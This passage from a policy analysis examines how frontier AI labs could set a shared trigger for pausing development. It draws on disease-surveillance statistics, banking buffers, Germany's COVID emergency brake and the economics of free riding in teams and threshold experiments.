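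These reports could supply an incident count across labs that uses one legal definition and is collected by someone other than a competitor. They would be a poor trigger as they stand, because a yearly figure could arrive many months after the incidents, and the definition excludes most of the smaller failures that might give early warning. The law's scope may also be too narrow. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later rounds of training. McCandlish's disclosure, which Faisal also reports, suggests that many of the Claude models released in 2026 could fall below that cutoff. If so, the state's count might omit incidents involving them.

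## Setting the trigger, with evidence from disease surveillance

Once the labs have a pooled indicator, they must choose the level at which they have to act. If it is too low, ordinary variation will stop every lab, and if it is too high, the alarm will come late or never. Moving the level reduces one error by increasing the other, although better data can reduce both. Public health agencies have long experience with this problem, because they also collect counts from many places and must decide when a rise is real.

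### What pooling does to noise

Suppose five labs each average four serious incidents per quarter, and incidents happen independently. By chance alone, each lab's count will vary with a standard deviation of 2, the square root of 4. The total will average 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.5. If the labs set each alarm to go off when a count is more than two standard deviations above its average, a single lab's alarm will go off at 9 incidents and the pooled alarm at 29.

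If the rate rises by half at every lab, each will average 6, well below the level that sets off its own alarm. But the total will average 30 and will set off the pooled alarm more often than not. If one lab's rate jumps from 4 to 10 while the others stay the same, that lab will probably set off its own alarm, but the total will average only 26. In general, pooling n labs makes a shared rise √n times larger relative to the noise, and a rise at only one lab √n times smaller. The benefit shrinks if the labs' counts vary together for reasons unrelated to danger, as when all five adopt the same monitoring tool in the same quarter.

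National flu figures can obscure large regional differences. *Outbreak Outlook* (Rivers, 2026) reported that flu-like illness accounted for only 2.1% of US outpatient visits in mid-October 2026. Yet more than 10% of flu tests were already positive in the region covering Arizona, California, Hawaii and Nevada. A month later, CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) showed the share of positive tests rising nationally and in seven of the ten regions, but falling in the other three.

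### A baseline plus a margin

The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses one of the simplest alarms. Each week, about 4,000 health care providers report how many of their patients have a fever with a cough or sore throat. According to CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, the agency combines these reports into one national percentage, weighted by state population, and compares it with a baseline. The baseline is the average percentage in weeks with little flu over the previous three seasons, plus two standard deviations. It was 3.1% in the 2025–26 season.

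If readings in quiet periods follow a bell curve, about one in 44 will by chance exceed a threshold two standard deviations above the mean. Labs that reported weekly would have a false alarm about once a year, while labs that reported quarterly would have one about every 11 years. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts the chance to about one in 740 per report. The labs therefore need to choose the threshold and the reporting period together.

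A baseline also depends on who reports and when. Regional baselines in 2025–26 ranged from 2.0% in the region around Kansas to 4.5% in the one around New York, and CDC warns against applying the national baseline to regions. For its map of flu activity, the agency adjusts each area's baseline every week to match the providers that reported. Labs could similarly adjust their shared baseline when a new member joins, by adding that lab's usual number of incidents.

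Regular recalculation can, however, hide a gradual rise. According to *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States*, the national baseline was 2.2% in 2018. A reading of 2.5% would have been above that baseline but below the one for 2025–26, although the two aren't directly comparable because CDC has since widened its definition of flu-like illness. If AI incidents rose steadily for several years, a baseline recalculated every year would rise too, and the higher number would gradually come to count as normal.

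### The Farrington method

Diseases have seasons and long-term trends, so a count that is alarming in July may be ordinary in January. The Farrington method, which Public Health England used for weekly outbreak detection, takes both into account. Noufaily, Morbey and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of statistical algorithms for daily syndromic surveillance aberration detection*, describe an improved version. It fits a curve to roughly five years of counts, giving less weight to past weeks that were unusually high so that old outbreaks don't inflate the forecast. From the curve, it calculates the expected count for the current week, μ, and an upper limit, U, that chance alone would rarely exceed. If the actual count is y, the exceedance score is

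X = (y - μ) / (U - μ),

and an alarm goes off when X is at least 1. For example, if the expected count is 20, the limit is 32 and the actual count is 35, the score is 15/12 = 1.25.

Frontier labs don't have five years of comparable data. The Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS), another CDC method, needs far less. Its simplest version compares today's count with the mean and standard deviation of the past seven days. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* explains that a variant leaves out the two most recent days so that the start of an outbreak doesn't immediately raise the baseline.

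All these methods detect departures from normal, so they work poorly for an indicator whose normal growth is the danger. If AI capability doubled every four months for years, a method fitted to this trend would raise no alarm as long as the doubling continued. Outbreak statistics therefore suit incident counts and sudden changes of pace, but labs would need a fixed threshold for capabilities.

### Cumulative sums

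Small increases that persist can be more worrying than one bad week, but a weekly limit misses them. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up. Factories have used it since the 1950s to notice when a production process drifts, according to *Cluster Detection Mechanisms for Syndromic Surveillance Systems*, and it is now common in disease surveillance. The formula is

S_t = max(0, S_{t-1} + x_t - m - k),

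where x_t is this week's count, m is the normal average and k is an allowance for small fluctuations. An alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a limit h. The sum never falls below zero, so a run of good weeks can't build up credit that hides a later rise.

Suppose the labs' pooled count is normally 10 a week, and they choose k = 2 and h = 8. Over six weeks they record 9, 13, 14, 13, 15 and 14 incidents.

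| Week | Count | Count minus 12 | Cumulative sum | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | -3 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 14 | 2 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 13 | 1 | 4 | No |
| 5 | 15 | 3 | 7 | No |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 9 | Yes |

A weekly limit two standard deviations above the average would be about 16, and no week reaches it. The cumulative sum raises an alarm in week 6 because five moderately high weeks in a row are unlikely to be chance. Setting h = 5 would have raised the alarm a week earlier but made false alarms more common, while h = 12 would not have raised one yet.

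### How well the alarms work

Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, compared 21 methods on simulated weekly counts with outbreaks of known size added. Four of the methods show the range of results.

| Method | Outbreak-free weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Outbreaks detected in their first week | Alarms that were correct |
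|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved Farrington | 1.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| CDC historical limits | 3.6% | 45.0% | 18.7% | 33.2% |
| Bayes 3 | 11.1% | 83.4% | 71.9% | 23.6% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% | 9.5% |

Without outbreaks, the improved Farrington method would give about one false alarm every two years, and CUSUM would give 23 a year. But Farrington missed more than half of the outbreaks. Bayes 3, which uses Bayesian statistics to predict the count from past weeks, did better than CUSUM on every measure here, so one method can both give more false alarms and miss more outbreaks than another.

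CUSUM's result also depends heavily on its settings, and Bédubourg and Le Strat used recommended or default ones. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* found that, on real outbreaks of this mosquito-borne virus in Western Australia, a version of CUSUM tuned for low false-alarm rates identified the important outbreaks better than EARS did. EARS was faster on the outbreaks it caught within a week. *A Simulation-Based Study on the Comparison of Statistical and Time Series Forecasting* also found that no method did best on every measure.

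In daily data, too, the most accurate method was not the quickest to detect outbreaks. Noufaily and colleagues found that, among methods that raised no alarm on more than 90% of outbreak-free days, Farrington was the most accurate day by day, but RAMMIE, another English method, detected more of the outbreaks and typically did so two to three days sooner.

Health agencies can tolerate many false alarms because an alarm usually only prompts an epidemiologist to investigate the data, and most alarms go no further. Stopping five companies' work after every alarm would be far more disruptive. About three in four of the Bayes 3 alarms were false, so stopping after each one would make sense only if preventing one real harm justified at least three unnecessary stops. With CUSUM, it would have to justify more than nine. Outbreaks occupied 6.2% of the simulated weeks, and if real dangers were rarer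 than that, a larger share of alarms would be false. If investigations were quick, a sensible scheme would let a sensitive alarm start one and require stronger evidence for a stop.

### Google Flu Trends

Even a well-chosen trigger fails if the indicator stops tracking what it is supposed to measure. In 2008, Google launched Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate flu-like illness a week or two before CDC's figures came out. Google had tested about 50 million search terms and kept the 45 that best matched past CDC data. The service underestimated the first wave of swine flu in 2009, which arrived outside the usual season, so Google revised it.

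The revised version erred in the other direction, overestimating flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014). At one point in the 2012–13 season, its estimate was more than double CDC's figure. Some of the chosen search terms had probably tracked winter more than flu. Google also kept changing its search engine, for example by suggesting related searches, which altered what people typed. A projection from three-week-old CDC data was more accurate than Flu Trends, and a combination of the two was more accurate than either. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

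Pretraining loss could drift in a similar way, since labs keep changing how they turn a pretrained model into a finished one. The combined estimate suggests using a fast proxy but regularly recalibrating it against a slower, more direct measure. For labs, that measure could be audited incidents or tests of finished models.

### Germany's emergency brake

In April 2021, Germany's parliament made a pooled infection figure an automatic trigger for COVID-19 restrictions. The federal and state governments had agreed in March that districts would tighten their rules when infections passed a certain level, but some states did not apply the agreement consistently. The new law, known as the federal emergency brake, made the restrictions mandatory. If a district's seven-day total exceeded 100 new cases per 100,000 residents for three consecutive days, restrictions began two days later. They included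 limits on private meetings, a night curfew and the closure of many businesses, and they applied to everyone in the district, including people who had followed every rule. Schools had a separate threshold of 165 for ending in-person teaching.

Restrictions ended two days after a district had stayed below 100 for five consecutive working days. Entry and exit used the same number, but the longer wait to leave guarded against rapid switching. The protection against noise was weaker than it sounds, because three consecutive seven-day totals share five days of data, so one large batch of reports could push up all three. Chance also mattered more in small districts. In a district of 50,000 people, a rate of 100 means 50 cases a week, and random variation alone would move the rate by about 14 in either direction, compared with about 3 in a city of a million.

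Infections fell soon after the law took effect, but it is unclear how much the brake contributed. Statisticians at LMU Munich found in May 2021 that the reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, had fallen before the brake could have had an effect. The brake may still have helped, since people may have reduced their contacts in anticipation of it, but some states had already tightened their rules, and vaccination and warmer weather were also helping. A government-appointed committee reported in 2022 that Germany had collected too little data to separate the effects of individual measures. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the curfew, the contact limits and the school closures in November 2021, but it ruled on whether they were lawful given the evidence at the time, not on how well they worked.

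Most districts were above 100 when the law began, which left few comparable districts without restrictions. This problem would be worse for a collective tripwire because every participating lab would act at once, making it hard to tell what would have happened otherwise.

### A cliff or a slope

Under the German rule, a district faced no federal restrictions at 99 but soon faced all the main ones at 101. A single cutoff like this is simple, but a tiny error near it can have a large effect. Banking regulators have a more gradual tool, the countercyclical capital buffer, which the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced in 2010. When credit across an economy grows unusually fast, banks must fund themselves with more capital, which absorbs losses if a crisis follows. The requirement rises for all banks that lend there, including those that have been careful.

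The calculation starts with the credit gap, which is total private credit as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), minus its long-term trend. If the gap is G percentage points, the guideline sets the extra capital, as a percentage of a bank's risk-weighted assets, at

buffer = 0 if G ≤ 2; 2.5 × (G - 2) / 8 if 2 < G < 10; and 2.5 if G ≥ 10.

With a gap of 6 points, the buffer is 1.25%, so a bank with $100 billion in risk-weighted assets needs $1.25 billion more capital. If statisticians have overestimated the gap by one point, the bank has to hold about $310 million more than it should. If the full 2.5% buffer instead took effect all at once at 6 points, the same error could raise the extra capital required from zero to $2.5 billion.

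Research at the Bank for International Settlements found the credit gap to be among the best single predictors of banking crises. However, the trend against which the gap is measured is hard to estimate in real time. Edge and Meisenzahl found in 2011 that later revisions to the US gap were about as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the estimated trend. A long boom also raises the trend, so the gap can then stay low for years even though debt is high.

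The formula was only a guide, and regulators often departed from it. When the pandemic began in 2020, most countries still had their buffers at zero, and the United States had never raised its own. Britain had set its buffer at 1%, even though credit was below trend, so the formula would have given zero. That let the Bank of England cut the buffer to zero in March 2020 to support lending. Britain and several other countries have since adopted a positive buffer for normal times, so they have something to release even if the warning fails.

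A slope would make it easier for labs to respond early. They might have to slow down only slightly at a low level of the indicator, then take stronger measures if it kept rising. A false alarm would then be less disruptive, and no lab could escape the whole obligation by reporting slightly under one number. But the banking schedule would be far too slow. Banks normally get up to 12 months to meet a higher buffer, and an indicator that doubled every four months would grow eightfold in that time.

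### The cost of delay

Suppose that labs report once a quarter, an office needs a month to add up the figures, and a panel needs another month to certify a crossing. If the indicator crosses the threshold just after the start of a quarter, almost five months pass before anyone has to act. If it doubles every T months and the delay is d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(d/T) in the meantime. To act before the indicator reaches a level L, labs must set the trigger at

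L × 2^(-d/T).

If the indicator doubles every four months, it grows 2.4-fold during a five-month delay, so the trigger must be set at about 42% of the level to be avoided.

The four-month figure comes from METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time. The horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in that growth to October 2024. By June 2026, Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, was citing METR for a doubling roughly every four months.

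That estimate is fairly stable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would put the trigger between 38% and 45%. But progress may have accelerated again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR recently estimated Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. If the time horizon's long-run trend sped up by the same factors, its doubling time would be about three months, with a range from two to five.

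| Doubling time | Trigger with a 1-month delay | Trigger with a 2-month delay | Trigger with a 5-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| 3 months | 79% | 63% | 31% |
| 4 months | 84% | 71% | 42% |
| 6 months | 89% | 79% | 56% |

A low trigger makes up for the delay only if growth continues. If progress stalled just after the indicator passed 42%, the labs would have stopped for a danger that never arrived. Faster reporting avoids this problem by allowing a higher trigger. CDC published its November flu report nine days after the end of the week it covered, so a rise at the start of that week took 16 days to appear. With a delay of 16 days and a doubling time of four months, the trigger could be set at 91% instead of 42%. However, early data are incomplete, and CDC labels all its weekly figures preliminary. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model,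 so most of a five-month delay would come from administration, which labs could shorten.

Noise in the measurement is harder to remove. Suppose labs wanted to act before any model reached a time horizon of 40 hours, a full working week. With a five-month delay, the trigger would be about 17 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. Cotra notes that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The data could not show whether the model was still below the trigger or already past 40 hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

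ErnestScribbler found that plausible systematic errors in the human completion times could also shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of growth. Labs could avoid much of this by defining the trigger relative to a known model, for example as twice the horizon of Opus 4.6 on the same tasks, because an error that affected both models equally would cancel out. But increasing the horizon by the same multiple is not always equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

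The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with the task lengths that AI handled in OpenAI's own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 20 months of growth. Labs that agreed on a threshold in hours but not on the tasks could therefore disagree by more than a year and a half about when they had to act.

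## Why a shared trigger invites free riding

Even with a well-chosen trigger, each lab has a reason to keep pushing the indicator up, because the lab keeps everything it earns from risky work, while any resulting stoppage falls on all the labs. This invites free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself.

### One more unit of risky work

Let a_i be the amount of risky work that lab i does. With n labs, the pooled indicator is

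X = a_1 + a_2 + ... + a_n + ε,

where ε is noise, such as miscounted incidents or bad luck. Every lab must stop when X exceeds the threshold T. Suppose that one more unit of risky work earns a lab g and raises the chance of a crossing by p, and that a stoppage costs each lab c. The lab gains from the work if g is greater than p × c. The labs as a group gain only if g is greater than n × p × c.

Suppose five labs share a tripwire, and crossing it triggers a stoppage that costs each lab $40 million. One more unit of risky work earns a lab $1 million and raises the chance of a crossing by 0.5 percentage points. The lab's own expected loss is 0.005 × $40 million = $0.2 million, so it goes ahead. But the other four labs also have an expected loss of $0.2 million each, which brings the total to $1 million and cancels the whole gain, even before counting any harm to the public. A stoppage would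 have to cost the lab $1 million / 0.005 = $200 million, five times as much, for the lab's fear of it to be enough of a restraint.

The effect of one more unit depends on how close the labs already are to the threshold. The figures below are for noise that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units.

| Total risky work | Chance of a crossing | Added by one more unit | Expected loss to the lab that does it | Expected loss to all five |
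|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units below T | 2% | 0.5 points | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 units below T | 16% | 2.4 points | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| At T | 50% | 4.0 points | 1.6 | 8.0 |
| 20 units above T | 98% | 0.5 points | 0.2 | 1.1 |

As a group, the labs would do best to stop adding risky work about 20 units below the threshold, where the chance of a stoppage is about 2%. If each lab decides for itself, they will continue until they are about 10 units below it, where the chance is about one in six. A shared trigger therefore does restrain them, but later than would be best for the group. If they end up well past the threshold, a crossing is almost certain and one more unit hardly changes the odds, so the restraint disappears. Fishing crews face a similar incentive when they race to fill a shared catch limit before the season closes.

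More noise makes the problem worse. If the standard deviation were 20 units instead of 10, one more unit would never raise the chance of a crossing by more than two percentage points. The lab's own expected loss from that unit would never exceed 0.8, so the trigger would not restrain any lab.

### Holmström's theorem

Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analyzed the general form of this problem. In his model, people can see what a team produces but not how hard each member works. He proved that if the team always divides exactly what it produces among its members, no way of dividing it will lead them all to work as hard as would be best for the team.

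Suppose five partners share their revenue equally, and one of them is considering working one more hour. The hour would bring in $100, and he would be willing to work it for slightly less than that. The hour is worthwhile for the team, but he would receive only $20 for it, so he doesn't work it.

Dividing the revenue more cleverly doesn't help, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*. When revenue falls by $100 in a team of five partners, nobody knows who worked less, so to deter every partner the team must cut each one's pay by about $100, or $500 in total. But a team that always pays out exactly what it earns can cut total pay by only $100, so the other $400 would have to go to someone outside the team.

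Holmström's solution is for an outsider to run a scheme that doesn't balance the budget. In Border's example, each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the best level and nothing if it falls short. Anyone who slacks even slightly loses the whole bonus, so nobody wants to be the first to slack. The members must not share the unpaid bonuses among themselves, or the penalty would disappear.

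In a collective stoppage, every lab loses and no lab collects what the others lose. Price wars punish cartel members in the same way. Holmström's theorem therefore doesn't rule out a collective tripwire. But the bonus scheme works so well because, without noise, any shortfall means that somebody slacked. When luck also affects the result, one member's conduct changes the odds of a penalty only slightly, so the penalty has to be much larger.

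There is also a second stable outcome, in which enough members slack that the team will miss its target anyway, and a member who works hard gets nothing for it. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that Holmström's solution doesn't generally work when members dislike risk. He shows that a "massacre" contract, which punishes every member but one after a bad result, can succeed in more cases than any other contract that keeps the money within the team. Five labs seem unlikely to agree to such a contract.

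### Charging every firm for the whole harm

Farm runoff poses the same problem for regulators. They can measure the pollution in a river but not what came from each farm, and the weather affects the total. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, an early version of an article she published in 1988, proposed a payment for each farm that depends only on the pollution in the river. If x is the measured level and L is the target, a farm pays

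t × (x - L) when x is at or below L, and

t × (x - L) + k when x is above L.

The first part, which economists call an ambient tax, charges farms when pollution exceeds the target and pays them when it is lower. The regulator applies the same rate, t, to every farm and sets it equal to the full harm that one more unit of pollution does. The second part, k, is a fixed penalty for missing the target. Either part alone can produce the right incentive. Karp, an economist at Berkeley, notes that Segerson drew on Holmström's analysis.

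Now suppose that one more unit of risky AI work causes expected harm of 3 to the labs and the public combined, and that a regulator uses the tax instead of a stoppage. Each lab's tax bill rises by 3 for every unit added to the total, whichever lab did the work. A lab that could earn 1 from one more unit would owe 3 more in tax, so it holds back. It no longer gains by leaving the others to bear the harm, because its own bill covers the full harm rather than a fifth of it.

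With the fixed penalty alone, the regulator would calculate the required penalty by dividing the gain from one more unit by the increase in the chance of crossing the threshold. In the example, that is 1 / 0.005 = 200, the same figure as before. A stoppage already costs each lab 40, so a fine of 160 on every lab would bring the total to 200.

Both versions let firms choose the cheapest way to cut pollution, and the regulator doesn't have to monitor every firm. In laboratory experiments published in 2002, the economist John Spraggon tested payments of this kind on groups of six. Charges that rose with the distance from the target brought the groups' totals close to it, even though individual members' choices varied widely. A fixed fine on everyone for missing the target worked much less well, probably because it has the same second stable outcome as Holmström's bonus scheme. Once the others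 have pushed the total past the target, one member can't avoid the fine by cutting back, but would still lower a charge that rises with the distance. This is another argument for a trigger that tightens gradually.

### Problems with large group penalties

The penalties in these schemes are very large compared with the harm. Under the tax, the five labs together pay 15 for each unit of harm worth 3. Under the fixed penalty, they pay 5 × 200 = 1,000 for every crossing. If all five behaved perfectly but still had a 2% chance of a crossing in each period, each would lose an average of 4 per period through bad luck. And a penalty of 200 deters a small lab no more than a penalty of 50 if losing 50 would already bankrupt it.

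Innocent firms pay as much as guilty ones. If one lab pushes the total 10 units over the target, each of the five owes 30. Segerson acknowledges that a pure penalty cannot compensate the "good" polluters, and suggests charging them a different tax rate and adjusting the penalty to match. But the regulator would need some idea of which firms are good, and the scheme exists because regulators usually lack that information.

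Unlike farms, AI labs leave records in their logs and chips. If auditors can establish which lab caused an incident, the regulator can impose a smaller penalty on that lab alone. Group penalties are easier to justify for risks that nobody can trace to one lab, such as the danger from how fast the whole field is moving.

Collusion can push the total in the opposite direction. Each unit the labs avoid saves them 15 as a group, so labs that coordinated would give up work worth up to 15 to prevent harm worth 3. If the total fell below the target, each lab would also collect a subsidy for the entire reduction, and Segerson warns that these subsidies could far exceed the benefit. Such coordination is fairly likely because labs in a pacing scheme would meet regularly.

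Firms can also leave. Segerson notes that farmers can escape the tax by giving up farming, so society can't make the burden too heavy. A lab could quit a voluntary scheme or move to another country, and its risky work would continue without counting toward the pooled total. Joining would make newcomers liable for the conduct of several larger rivals. This might deter some careless new labs, but it would also protect incumbents from competition by careful ones.

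Finally, the regulator needs to know how much restraint costs the firms, how much harm the firms do, and how each firm's actions affect the total. Segerson lists these requirements as a disadvantage even for river pollution, and estimates of harm are far less reliable for AI risk.

Segerson and Wu (2006) studied a milder scheme in which firms first try to meet the target voluntarily, under threat of an ambient tax if they fail. This can lead firms to reduce pollution at the lowest total cost, but other outcomes may also be stable, depending on the tax's design and whether the regulator can apply it retroactively. A stoppage that took effect only after a grace period would be a comparable threat for labs.

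### Experiments with a known threshold

A shared threshold doesn't always lead people to free ride. Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran one of the first experiments on this in 2008. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the game they used. Each player in a group of six received €40, and the group had ten rounds to collect €120 for a climate fund, with each player giving €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, players kept whatever they hadn't given. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

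A player who gave the fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. If nobody gave anything, each player could expect to keep €4 when the risk of loss was 90%, €20 when it was 50% and €36 when it was 10%. Cooperation therefore had a higher expected payoff only at 90%, yet just about half of the groups facing that risk reached the target. One group in ten reached it at 50%, and none did at 10%.

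The players in that experiment couldn't talk to each other. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later version by Tavoni and colleagues. For the first three rounds, the software made three players give the maximum and the other three give nothing, which left those three richer. Once the players could choose, the richer three still gave much less. Letting players announce nonbinding pledges greatly improved the groups' chances of success, because the rich players could signal that they would make up the difference. This matters for labs, whose resources are also very unequal.

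In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let all players communicate and varied what they knew about the threshold. The 400 participants played in groups of ten. Each could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, everyone lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

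When the players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one player gave far less than pledged. When the threshold was known but the size of the loss was uncertain, from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. But when a spinning wheel chose the threshold afterward, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely, all ten groups failed. They bought 77 chips on average, too few even for the lowest possible threshold. Another ten groups, who knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, did no better.

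The difference comes from how much one chip can achieve. With a known threshold of 150, each of the ten players can buy 15 chips, and then every chip is needed. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, after giving up the 5-cent return on it, but loses €15. With an uncertain threshold, each chip beyond the hundredth raises the chance of success by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, or 20 cents with the return, which is less than the chip's €1 price. The same chip is worth €2 to the group. The five labs face the same conflict, since the risky work is worthwhile for each lab but not for the group.

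### How much uncertainty is too much

The same reasoning gives a limit on how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation stops paying. If W is the width of the range of possible thresholds, an expensive chip raises the chance of success by 1/W. Buying it is in a player's interest as long as W is no larger than

loss / (cost of a chip - own return) = 15 / (1 - 0.05) = 15.8 chips.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with five ranges, all centered on 150.

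| Possible thresholds | Width | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups with a width of 10 still had at least a 30% chance of success. With a width of 20, all ten groups failed. The first and last rows match the 2012 results, apparently because the two papers share those games, so the later paper doesn't independently confirm them.

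For the labs, the corresponding limit is the loss from a stoppage divided by the gain from one more unit of risky work, or 40 / 1 = 40 units. An increase of 0.5 points per unit corresponds to a crossing point that could lie anywhere in a range of 200 units, five times that limit. The labs could therefore remove the incentive to free ride by making the loss from a stoppage five times as large or by measuring five times as precisely. Better measurement seems much more realistic.

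Labs also have an advantage over climate negotiators, who can't choose where a tipping point lies, because labs can set their own trigger at an exact, published number. A lab deciding whether to hold back only has to know when the stoppage will come, even though the real danger level may be unknown. Labs lose that advantage if the indicator is noisy, if they disagree about what counts toward it, or if they doubt that anybody will enforce the stoppage. A known threshold also encourages people to do only just enough to meet it. With the threshold fixed at 150, the groups contributed 150.9 chips on average. Labs would therefore need to place their trigger well short of real danger.

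Making the threshold clearer partway through may not be enough. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a ten-round game like Milinski's, in which most groups knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. In round six, some of those groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range increased cooperation, and it didn't reliably prevent the loss. In earlier experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review, though, people contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with none.

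All these games had anonymous players, small stakes and contributions that everybody could see afterward. Frontier labs know each other well, have billions of dollars at stake and can hide much of what they do. Knowing each other probably helps the labs cooperate, but being able to hide their actions almost certainly makes cooperation harder.

### The view that no lab can slow down alone

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 similarly warned that competition in their own industry discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked for help building the tools to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

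The statement later reached 1,324 signatures, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The signers include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi cites an early count in which signers made up about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies.

The signers disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, would prefer labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response in a crisis.

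Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the labs' situation as a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would prefer to race even if all the others slowed down. But the signers seem to mean that they would slow down if they could be sure the others would too, which is a coordination problem, like the games with a known threshold. Labs in a coordination problem mainly need proof that their rivals have stopped, while those in a prisoner's dilemma also need penalties. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that would verify a slowdown and bind every company at the same time.

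A signature is weak evidence of which problem the labs face, because signing is easy. When the threshold was most uncertain, Barrett and Dannenberg's players also pledged generously, and 82% then gave less than they had promised. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports a similar doubt from Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, who pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

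The labs' explanation also reveals a weakness of shared stoppages. A lab that pauses alone fears that its rivals will overtake it. If all the labs stop together, none loses ground to another member, so each is hurt less by the stoppage. This makes labs more willing to join, but also less afraid of the threshold being crossed.

OpenAI's experience suggests that labs could lose even less from a narrow stoppage. On August 7, OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure environments because of preliminary evidence of dangerous hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of chips allocated to those models fell by 59.2% in the following week. But OpenAI gave more chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. If labs could recover even half of their losses from a stoppage this way, the loss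 in the example would fall from 40 to 20, and each lab's expected loss from one more unit of risky work would fall from 0.2 to 0.1.

Competitors outside the scheme have the opposite effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States can't pause because China won't. If he is right about China, a stoppage would hurt members more, because outsiders would gain on them. That would give them a stronger reason to avoid crossing the threshold, but a weaker reason to join the scheme.

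### Whether safety should depend on rivals

Altman raised a different objection at a San Francisco conference in September. He said that no company should make its safety depend on what its rivals do (Constantin, 2026, *“The world is right to be afraid,” Sam Altman says*). He also said that companies should be ready to slow down or even stop if they can't proceed safely (赵, *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*). On this view, a lab that believes its next model is dangerous should hold it back even if others don't, and "we can't slow down alone" is an excuse.

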